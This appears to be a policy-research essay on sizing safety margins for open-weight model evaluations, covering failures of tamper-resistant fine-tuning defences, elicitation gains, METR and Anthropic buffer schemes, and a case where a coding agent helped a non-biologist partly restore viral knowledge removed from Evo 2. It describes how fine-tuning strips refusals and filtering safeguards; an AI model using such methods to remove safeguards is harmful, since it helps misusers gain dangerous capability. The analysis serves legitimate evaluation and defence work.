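Much of the evidence about persistent attackers comes from research on defences against malicious fine-tuning. Researchers train a model so that its safeguards should survive further training, then attack it and report how well the safeguards held. These experiments mostly measure whether a safeguard breaks, but they are still relevant to safety margins because a reassuring result may depend on which attack the tester chose, whether the tester is a defender or an evaluator.

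Two defences are the standard examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful material. In its main tests, the protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks while training the model to resist them. The paper claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 training steps and reported tests against 28 simulated attackers, though most of these were variations on the same kind of attack.

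Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with the original model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times with different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples). For both RepNoise and TAR, they found that changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. Different training software, slightly different settings, or a small change in how the testers formatted their questions could also reverse the result. The attacks they list for TAR run for only 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number TAR was supposed to withstand.

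The RepNoise paper had disclosed some of this in an appendix. It describes a stronger attack that defeats the method, and reports that at the same setting the defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed during the first pass with another. This openness is a good model for evaluators, but a reader who saw only the main results would have thought the defence much more robust than the appendix shows.

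A 2026 paper, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), shows that the problem persists. It compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, and initially used a single seed. The table shows how harmful each model became after the same long attack, with lower scores being better for the defender:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
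| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

RepNoise looks clearly better on the first seed alone, but it is worse on average. Even the average overstates its robustness, because an attacker can run all three attacks and keep the most harmful model, which scores 44.4. Similarly, in tests of dangerous capability, an evaluator who trains a model once sees only one possible result, while a persistent attacker can train it many times and use the most capable version.

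### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* tests an even simpler change, in which the attacker keeps fine-tuning for longer. The researchers applied six defences separately to each of four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each of the 24 protected models on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, making three passes through the set. They did this at three learning rates, which set how much the weights are adjusted at each step, for a total of 72 runs. For comparison, they attacked the four unprotected models in the same way.

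They paused each run at 21 points to measure harmfulness and general ability. For harmfulness, another model scored answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale of 0 to 1, based on how useful each answer would be to the person asking. For ability, they used 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning.

The protected model became more harmful in all 72 runs, though some of the increases were too small to matter. They ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. The comparison with unprotected models is more informative. The defences made practically no difference at the highest learning rate, where the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

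The attack damaged the model's general ability in some runs but not others. One protected version of Llama 2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness while its general ability improved. A version of Qwen3 with a defence called VAA reached 0.363 in harmfulness and then fell back to 0.241, and its ability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. That is about what guessing would score on four-option questions, so the attacker would have been left with a fairly useless model.

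VAA also produced the one clear success, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the attack on a model called Zephyr, at all three learning rates. But the protected Zephyr was much less capable than the ordinary one before the attack, scoring 0.425 against 0.664, so few developers would want to release it. The researchers also say they can't tell whether this defence would survive a longer attack, because three passes is a limited attack.

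The study was also limited to one seed for each run, one set of harmful examples and one type of training, and it repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. So in many cases the defences caused little delay, and the attacker needed very little persistence.

### Broken safeguards and new capability

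The harmfulness score in *A Few Steps Further* rises when a model stops refusing and gives a useful answer, which it may have been able to give before fine-tuning. These results therefore don't show that gpt-oss must also become dangerous if someone trains it for long enough.

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before it measured what biology training added, so an attacker has nothing more to gain from removing them. To show that persistence would take gpt-oss over the High threshold, someone would have to find that longer or better training keeps raising scores on difficult biology or cyber tasks after the refusals are gone. The defence studies are a good reason to run that experiment, but evaluators can't use them to predict its result.

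O'Brien and colleagues come closer to measuring capability. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out texts related to biological threats, so that the models would lack that knowledge altogether. They then tried to add the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models largely resisted the attack for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. If the result holds for larger models, adding knowledge is much harder for an attacker than only removing refusals.

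However, the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips (Nvidia processors for AI data centres), or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $170 at an illustrative price of $5 per GPU-hour. The $1 million at the bottom of OpenAI's assumed range would pay for nearly 6,000 times as much computation. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many and that a few thousand more would cost an attacker almost nothing. They also describe their result as a lower bound on the worst case, since a different attack might work better.

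The researchers think the attacker's main difficulty may be finding enough good data. They made two passes through a training set of 24,453 documents. As with OpenAI's security challenges, an attacker might gain more by paying for new material than by repeating the old, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

The researchers also tried a different attack, in which they gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model could use the passage well, even though it had never learned the subject. Combining filtering with another defence made the model worse at this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This weakness matters less if the attacker could have found and understood the passage without help, and more if the passage is hard to interpret, because the model is then supplying expertise that the attacker lacks.

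OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss used a similar combination, but without the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A team with more time could train the helpful-only model on those documents, under tight security, until several new batches of data in a row failed to raise the score.

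## How large should a buffer be, and in what unit?

When the developer can't determine from a curve or an expert team what a stronger attacker would add, it has to choose the margin m largely by judgement. The size of the margin means little without a unit, which can be points on a test, a multiple of computing power, or a multiple of the length of task the model can complete. A margin that looks large in one unit can be small in another.

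### Points on a test

Score points are the easiest unit to apply because the test already produces them. But the effort an attacker needs to gain a point varies along the scale. Most tests have a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between, so scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as models improve.

The model in the running example scored 41 against a threshold of 54, a gap of 13 points. Suppose that each doubling of the attacker's compute multiplies the model's odds of success by 1.5, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The compute needed to close a 13-point gap then depends on where the gap lies:

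| Measured score | Threshold | Compute needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | about 11 times the evaluator's |
| 41 | 54 | about 2.5 times |
| 82 | 95 | about 11 times |

The figure of 1.5 is invented, but any curve with roughly this shape gives the same pattern. A company rule such as "always leave 13 points" would therefore protect against a much richer attacker at the ends of the scale but only a slightly richer one in the middle. The protection would also vary between tests, because tests can differ in how widely their questions are spread across levels of difficulty.

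### Task length

METR's 2024 example evaluation protocol uses a different unit, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can do. It covers AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish, including systems stolen and fine-tuned for that purpose. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced scale, partly so that developers could state a safety buffer on it.

The evaluator sorts tasks into seven levels. Level L holds tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so each level covers tasks four times as long as the one below. The table gives two of the protocol's made-up success profiles, with METR's rounded time ranges:

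| Level | Time for a person | Example of a task | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research or coding | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix a fault on a Linux server | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Build a plausible phishing site | 50% | 85% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 10% | 70% |
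| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm and turn a network into a botnet | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a total L, and converts the total into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

For profile A, L is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34, which METR rounds to 3.3, and H is about 1.7 hours. A model that completes every task at levels 0 to 2 and nothing longer shows why the formula works. Its L is 3, so its H is 4³ = 64 minutes, the length of the longest task it can do. Real models fail at some short tasks and complete some long ones, and adding the averages lets these offset each other.

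A fourfold buffer is easy to apply on this scale because multiplying H by four adds one to L. The buffer raises Profile A from 3.34 to 4.34, or from 1.7 hours to 6.8. If the developer had set its threshold at 8 hours, the model would pass.

Profile B has an H of 8.2 hours, slightly more than four times that of profile A. To get from A to B, a model's success rate would have to rise from 50 to 85 per cent on tasks of one to four hours, and from 10 to 70 per cent on day-long tasks. A developer who adds a fourfold buffer assumes that no attacker will improve the model by quite that much.

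METR offers the 8-hour threshold and the fourfold task-length buffer as illustrations, not recommendations. It tells evaluators to adjust the score for changes that may be made to the model after the test, such as several months of further elicitation, or fine-tuning by others if the developer publishes the weights. It does not specify how large the adjustment should be.

METR offers one threshold for H, one hour, which it calls very conservative. Below that, it thinks a developer is unlikely to create more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophic harm by holding the model's weights, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up by a further factor of four. The factor of four refers to effective compute, not task length, and METR had no measured way to convert one into the other. Profile A is already above the threshold, and so are today's leading models, judging by AISI's estimate that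 the best can complete cyber tasks of about 14 hours when given a large token budget.

#### What the average hides

On METR's scale, a gain of 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to L at any level and so raises H by about 15 per cent. Going from 0 to 10 per cent on month-long tasks therefore counts the same as going from 70 to 80 per cent on hour-long ones. METR concedes that the step from 0 to 10 per cent should count for more.

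Its defence is that most of the tasks are routine steps that a model would have to chain together. If a plan needs six such steps and the model has an independent 10 per cent chance at each, the whole plan has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. This defence is weaker for tasks where an attacker needs only one success and can retry in private. For those, METR suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the budget and letting it divide that budget among attempts.

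Another of METR's profiles has a 20 per cent success rate on month-long tasks but only 70 per cent on tasks of several minutes. Its total is a modest-sounding 2.8 hours. METR would treat such an odd profile as a red flag and assume that the total was misleading. An attacker who wanted to create a worm would care about the 20 per cent success rate on month-long tasks and very little about the total.

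### Compute

"Four times the compute" can refer to the compute used for the attack or for the whole model. An evaluator who fine-tuned with 4 units of compute might ask what an attacker with 16 would achieve, and would need a fitted curve to answer. Safety policies have more often used effective compute, which is the compute used for the whole model, adjusted for better algorithms.

Anthropic (2023) used this unit in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about when it would test its models and what it would do if they became dangerous. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in technique. If a new method uses 1 unit of compute to reach a performance that used to take 3, the run counts as 3 units. In practice, Anthropic proposed to track a measure of capability, such as how well the model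 predicts text it has not seen.

Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to trigger before a model reached the level it was worried about. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the trigger and that level. If the trigger is at 1 unit and the dangerous level is at 6, a model just below 1 unit passes, and Anthropic may then train it to just below 4 units before testing again. The test then triggers, and effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 6 units. Anthropic wanted this extra room so that training could continue while the tests ran.

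Most of the sixfold buffer therefore covered Anthropic's own training between tests. If a developer uses the same sixfold buffer for an open-weight model that they have finished training, it must instead cover further training by other people.

Anthropic handled later enhancements in two other ways. It repeated the tests every three months to catch better fine-tuning and tools, and it counted a model as dangerous if the model could reach the dangerous level with extra post-training costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. (Post-training means any improvement after the main training run, from fine-tuning to better prompts.)

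For an open model, the 1 per cent allowance can be far too small, because it scales with the cost of training the model and an attacker's budget does not. One per cent of gpt-oss-120b's training is 21,000 H100-hours, or $42,000 to $84,000 at the illustrative prices of $2 and $4 an hour, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million. For a model that cost $200 million to train, 1 per cent would be $2 million.

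### How large have later gains been?

A developer could size the buffer by looking at how much others have improved models that had already been tested. The older evidence is more direct, but it comes from models that are now well out of date.

#### METR's GPT-4 agents

In its 2024 study of post-training, METR built agents on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, mostly in programming, question answering and estimation. With the same simple scaffold, raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had post-trained up to June 2023 on 30 per cent. METR compares this gain to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

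METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A developer who had tested only the raw model would have needed a buffer of about 33 points to cover all the later gains, while one who had tested the June 2023 version would have needed about 8. METR tentatively concludes that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. Good elicitation therefore reduces the buffer a developer needs, and is probably less of a burden than withholding a model because the buffer is too large.

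A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so a safety margin should reflect how large the gain could plausibly be. Each of METR's success rates has an uncertainty of about 6 points either way. If the two errors were independent, the gain could have been as large as 16 points. The upper limit is probably somewhat lower because both agents attempted the same tasks, but a buffer of 8 points would still have covered only the middle estimate of the gain.

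METR lists reasons why its figures may be wrong in either direction. It favoured tasks on which current agents had some success, which may exaggerate the differences between agents, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, few of the tasks concerned dangerous capabilities, for which OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. METR also could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, which offered supervised training but no access to the weights. Someone attacking an open-weight model isn't limited to such a service, so METR's 8 points may be a poor guide to how much they could add.

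#### Gains as multiples of training compute

Different techniques help on different tests, so their gains in points are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach its enhanced score without the enhancement. If it would have needed five times as much, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

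One of their calculations shows the method. A new way of training a model to check mathematical solutions raised the score by 8 points. On the same test, about 200 times more training compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52 to 72. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the improvement was equivalent to roughly eight times the training compute.

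The researchers ran no experiments of their own and took their data from published papers. Most of the enhancements they examined came out above 5, and some above 20:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% |
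| Training a model to answer questions with a web browser | over 13 on one test | about 0.01% |
| Generating 100 solutions and letting a trained checker choose | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% |

These figures, which suggest that a single cheap technique could use up a sixfold buffer, are too pessimistic for a developer who tests well. Most of these techniques are now routine, and a competent evaluator will have used them already, so the buffer has to cover only techniques that come later or that the evaluator missed. The gains are also narrow. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic, whereas 20 times the training compute usually improves almost all of its abilities.

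The same improvement can also count as a larger gain on a test where extra training helps less. In the checking example, if 200 times the compute had raised the score by only 10 points, the 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of about 70. A huge multiple may therefore mean that an enhancement is powerful, or just that extra training does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues used a fitted line to estimate a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of fine-tuning and voting. They consider some of their estimates implausibly high and trust the overall pattern more than any single figure.

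#### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent measurements mostly concern run-time compute. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on several benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and compared their scores at the usual published budgets and at much larger ones. On FrontierMath, which has research-level mathematics problems, using ten times as many tokens raised scores by 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across many subjects, using nearly eighty times as many tokens raised scores by 11.9 points. On TerminalBench, where models work at a computer's command line, the usual budget was already large and scores rose by only 1.3 points.

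Using the average gain of about 12 points as the buffer would be risky, because the gains varied so much between models that the reported spread is almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. Evaluators may therefore need a larger buffer for an attacker who can check answers than for one who can't, even if both have the same number of tokens.

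McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models tended to solve harder tasks at large budgets, so a buffer based on last year's model could be too small for this year's.

With a larger token budget, the best models in AISI's cyber tests could reliably complete tasks about seven times as long. This one change to the test settings had a larger effect than a fourfold buffer allows for. In profile A, a sevenfold increase would raise the model's score from 1.7 hours to about 12, over the 8-hour threshold, even though the model passed with a fourfold buffer. The comparison is loose because AISI counted only tasks that a model completed at least 80 per cent of the time, while METR's score combines success rates at every length.

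Controlled measurements of the effect of better scaffolding are scarce too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five recent models and reports no known earlier controlled comparison of scaffolds across current leading models on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

None of these studies measures how much a stronger fine-tuning attack adds to the score after a good one, which is what an open-weight developer most needs to know. The measured score S already includes the few points that OpenAI's extra biology training added to gpt-oss, so the buffer has to cover whatever a better-equipped attacker would add beyond that.

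METR gives a rule of thumb instead of a measurement. If a team at an AI developer spends a month on elicitation without finding much greater capability, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It adds that the team might have missed an easy trick, and that general progress in the field could make the same gains possible with much less effort later.

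### What policies require

According to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on preset tests in October 2024 and instead had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each dangerous level. It made this change because preset tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It kept the fourfold interval in effective compute but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six.

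The main text of Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, sets no fourfold interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to discussing any significantly more capable model when it releases one. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its recommendations for the industry call for strong arguments about safety. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July.

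There is a good case for the change, because a written argument can cover the quality of the elicitation, the likely attackers and the weaknesses of the tests, which a factor of six cannot. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from danger than whether Anthropic had kept to its factor of six. Anthropic partly makes up for this with outside review, which is required when a risk report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and publish their view of its reasoning.

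The EU's code of practice for AI developers also requires a safety margin without giving a number. Companies that sign the code must include the margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and for improvements after testing, but each company chooses its size. Together, the margin and the code's rule that elicitation should match the resources of likely misusers cover both S and m without fixing either.

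OpenAI did not publish a buffer for gpt-oss, and readers can't calculate one because it also kept its thresholds private. Google DeepMind admits that elicitation has no clear end point, which is a reason to have a margin but doesn't help in choosing its size.

Some developers may prefer to build the caution into the threshold. In a template policy, METR deliberately sets benchmark thresholds low and has the developer forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed them. Lowering T by 10 points has the same effect on the decision as adding 10 points to S. But this is harder for outsiders to assess unless the developer states both the level it is worried about and the lower level at which it will act.

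In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) asks evaluators to declare that they believe the safety margin is large enough. This means they believe their projection won't significantly underestimate what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. The declaration gives named people a reason to make the estimate carefully, though it doesn't itself improve the estimate.

### Is a rough number better than none?

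One fair criticism of numerical buffers is that nobody has calibrated them. METR acknowledges that it hasn't verified its task-length score by experiment, and would like to show that the score rises smoothly with effective compute. Until someone shows this, a developer can't tell whether a sixfold buffer in compute is larger or smaller than a fourfold buffer in task length. Four is a convenient number because each level on METR's scale is four times as long as the last, but that spacing is unrelated to what attackers can achieve.

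Buffers can also count the same risk several times. An evaluator following METR's advice may count easily fixable failures as successes and require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie below the threshold. A developer may then add a lenient pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe one that Anthropic used in 2023. The model passed a task if it succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. If four such precautions each double the margin, together they multiply it by sixteen, and the developer may not realise this.

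Multiplying separately measured gains creates the same problem. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements aimed at the same task overlap, making their combined gain much smaller than the product. On one test of school mathematics, they estimated that fine-tuning helped as much as using 5 times the compute, and that fine-tuning and voting together helped only as much as using 6 times. The best protection is to include in S everything the evaluator can do, and to state exactly which remaining gains the buffer covers.

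An oversized buffer leads to false alarms, which can halt training. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training and investigate when a test triggered without the right safeguards in place. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would have had to write new tests and revise the policy before resuming. METR also recommends pausing to develop better tests, but warns that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants. After several false alarms, a company may also take a real alarm less seriously.

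The most serious objection for open-weight models is that a buffer in one unit can miss a change in another. If someone writes a better scaffold or allows the model more tokens, the model can do more, even though its weights and its effective compute, as Anthropic proposed to track it, stay the same. Anthropic's calendar interval dealt with such changes for a hosted model, but it doesn't help once the weights are public. Task length can also understate danger. METR notes that a model could be very dangerous without doing well on METR's long tasks, for example if it were superhuman at short, narrow ones. A virologist may need only a few minutes to spot the mistake in a failed protocol, but that answer could help an attacker more than a day of competent programming.

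These objections show that buffers are crude, but leaving the buffer out doesn't avoid them. A developer that approves a model whenever S is below T has set m to zero, which is the same as choosing a factor of one. Zero is among the hardest values to defend, because nearly all the measurements above found some gain from further work. This argument supports having a buffer but not any particular factor, such as four or six, and a poorly chosen number may reassure people more than it should.

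A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by publishing the size of gain that would change its decision. For profile A and a threshold of 8 hours, that is 8 divided by 1.7, or about 4.7. Readers can compare this break-even factor with evidence they trust. If the evaluator tested with a small token budget, the sevenfold gain that AISI measured suggests that 4.7 is too little. The developer is in a much stronger position if the evaluator already used a large budget, because the whole factor is then left to cover better fine-tuning and tools.

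The same calculation works in points or in attack compute, and a developer can report the result in more than one unit when an attacker could improve the model in more than one way. The calculation requires the developer to disclose T.

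## How does the gap change after release, and has any margin been checked in hindsight?

A developer sets its safety margin on release day, using the attacks it knows about. The weights stay the same after that, but the best available attack keeps improving. In the running example, the model scores 41 after the evaluator's fine-tuning and the threshold is 54, so an attacker would have to add 13 points. Suppose the best attack on release day would add 8 points, and new methods add another 3 points a year. The best attack would then bring the model to the threshold 20 months after release, even though the developer's estimate was correct on release day.

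A margin therefore has to last roughly until attackers have a better open model to use. Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker's skill, budget and time horizon before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Without a stated time horizon, nobody can check the margin fairly later, because the developer can always say it was never meant to last that long.

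### Why attacks keep improving

People can apply new training methods to old models. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, shortly before OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity reasoning model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An evaluator testing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 could hardly have anticipated this kind of training, though this example doesn't show that the model became dangerous.

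Some improvements also cost very little. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting score, using 8 H100-hours and no outside help. At the illustrative prices of $2 and $4 an hour, the compute would cost $16 to $32. A relative gain of 40 per cent would raise a score of 30 by 12 points, which could use up most of a 13-point margin. The researchers argue that attackers can keep improving an agent when they have a reliable way to check success and a financial motive, and that a single assessment will miss this.

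Compute also gets cheaper, though estimates can easily overstate how fast. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 cloud prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Most of that twentyfold fall comes from the assumed price of a chip-hour, which drops from $32 to $2, while the number of chip-hours drops only from about 34,000 to 21,000. The $32 is a list price, so the real fall was probably smaller. But even a fivefold fall would let someone with $1 million afford an attack that previously cost $5 million.

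Other people's published work saves the attacker money too. The report on the Llama 3.1 security model cites Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, a public model that its makers trained on 22,000 handmade examples about cybersecurity and hacking. Anyone can download it and train it further without paying for the examples. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have public "uncensored" versions, so later attackers often don't need to remove refusals themselves.

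People who publish such work usually have legitimate aims, like the biology start-up in METR's example, but their training can still make a model more dangerous. A threat model that counts only malicious actors leaves out most of the money and talent that will go into improving an open model.

### Forecasting and repeated testing

The developer can forecast how much attacks will improve, or repeat the test as they improve, because no test team can do in advance all the machine-learning research that others will publish while the model is in use.

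A forecast of the gap has to combine the rate of improvement with how long the model will be worth attacking. Past gains are a rough guide to the rate, but Davidson and colleagues note that some gains happen only once, while others, such as better synthetic training data, can continue for years. They add that larger models often benefit more, so a forecast based on small models may be too low for a large one.

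Sudden jumps are harder to forecast. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, said the institute's results up to then could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps. If open models did, a developer who had set a margin by extending the earlier trend would have made it too small.

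A developer who controls the model can test it repeatedly and does not need to forecast far ahead. If the weights are public, a later test may find a problem just as reliably, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

The result can still change what other people do. AISI treats the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open one as a period in which defenders can prepare. Defenders could learn from a later test of an open model that this period has ended sooner than expected. Righetti and colleagues favour safeguards that don't depend on controlling the weights, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to new datasets on dangerous pathogens. Repeated tests would help governments decide how urgently they need such measures, and would let developers see whether their last margin was too small before they publish the next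 model.

Testing is most useful after hosted access begins and before the weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran during this period. The developer, Moonshot AI, had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. But the four days before the planned release date left little time for a fine-tuning attack, and the assessment describes none.

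### The Evo 2 case

Many threat models assume that attackers lack expertise, but AI agents that write and run code may be making that assumption out of date. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. As a safety measure, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. Expert teams had already shown that further training could partly undo this exclusion. In March 2026, Righetti and colleagues at GovAI tested whether someone without a biology background could do the same with a coding agent's help.

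Kamile Lukosiute, one of the three authors, made the attempt over a weekend using Anthropic's Claude Code. She had no experience in biology but had worked as an AI engineer. The agent did most of the technical work and never refused. The authors report a cost of about $760 but are inconsistent about whether this includes the agent's usage, which may have added around $100.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA would give a perplexity of 4. On the viral sequences used in training, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On similar sequences that the model had not seen, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They stopped before the training had levelled off, so a longer run might have produced a clearer result.

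The case is weaker evidence about complete novices than its headline suggests. Lukosiute's engineering background probably helped, and she had to keep prompting the agent when it made mistakes or got stuck. She also had training code that other researchers had published after the expert team started its work. That team took several weeks, but without a control group nobody can tell how much of the time saved was due to the agent. Predicting viral sequences better also isn't the same as being able to design or make a virus. The authors think the modified model poses little risk, because other public models already do better on some of the tasks relevant to misuse.

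Still, the experiment is a serious problem for a margin that relies on attackers being unable to do the engineering. OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills who could not build a comparable model from scratch. A coding agent could bring a novice closer to that skill level and help a skilled attacker get closer to building such a model.

Some kinds of expertise will probably stay scarce for longer than coding skill. Righetti and colleagues compare AlphaFold 2's training cost of about $1 million with the roughly $12 billion spent on the protein data it learned from. If an attack needs data like that which isn't public, better coding won't supply it. Laboratory skill is a separate obstacle. A developer should therefore state which kind of expertise its margin assumes attackers lack, and expect the assumption about coding to stop holding first.

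### Has any margin held?

The obvious way to check OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High is to attack the same model with newer methods and compare the results with OpenAI's worst-case scores. No published study appears to have done this, and nobody has shown publicly whether the margin held.

Outsiders would find the comparison hard to make because OpenAI built several of the biology tests itself or with partners and has not disclosed the threshold. Many other models have no first score to compare with. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers of biological AI models ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases.

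Some older models were tested a second time, though not to check a stated margin. In the GPT-4 Turbo case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, a new scaffold added 66 points on a single attempt, so even a margin of 60 points would have been too small. METR added 8 points to OpenAI's version of GPT-4. A margin of 13 points would have covered that gain, but not the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty.

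The difference probably comes largely from the quality of the first attempt. The early GPT-4 Turbo test used a poor scaffold, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 well for general use before METR started. OpenAI's biology attack on gpt-oss looks more like the METR case, while its cyber attack, which had unfixed tool errors, somewhat resembles the GPT-4 Turbo test. But both GPT-4 studies tested hosted models, and neither used newer methods to fine-tune weights directly, so they don't establish what would happen to gpt-oss.

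Evo 2's developers relied on leaving data out of training as a safety measure, and later work weakened that measure. They tested the model before release and have publicly acknowledged the problem. But they did not publish a margin, meaning a measured score, a threshold and an allowance for stronger attacks, so the later experiments can't show whether such an allowance would have been large enough.

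### How to run a proper check

A proper check would start from the exact weights that OpenAI released and use the same questions, grading and number of attempts as before. OpenAI would give its original threshold to an independent body, such as AISI, before anyone saw the new results. The testers would then make three separate attacks:

- They would repeat OpenAI's original attack, to confirm that the test still gives about the same score.
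- They would spend the same amount again using the best current methods, to measure what better methods add.
- They would use current methods with a larger budget, to measure what a richer attacker adds.

Suppose the three attacks on the model in the running example score 41, 47 and 52. Better methods have added 6 points and the larger budget another 5. The model still scores below 54, so the margin has held against these testers, but only 2 of the original 13 points remain. If the last attack had scored 56, the margin would have failed. Either result would be more useful than further argument about whether 13 points is enough.

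The testers should also run the most capable modified versions of gpt-oss that other people have published. This takes little effort and includes work by people the testers would not have thought to hire. The testers would need to check that nobody had trained those versions on the test questions.

TroubleshootingBench would be a good test to use, because its protocols were not available online when OpenAI built it. OpenAI wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols but compared models and experts on only one of the three. For a score near 26 per cent, that gives a standard error of about 6 points, which makes the 11-point gap between gpt-oss and the experts hard to monitor. Using all 156 questions could cut the error to about 3.5 points. The improvement would be smaller if a model tends to get all the questions on a protocol right or wrong together, and experts would have to answer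 the additional questions too.

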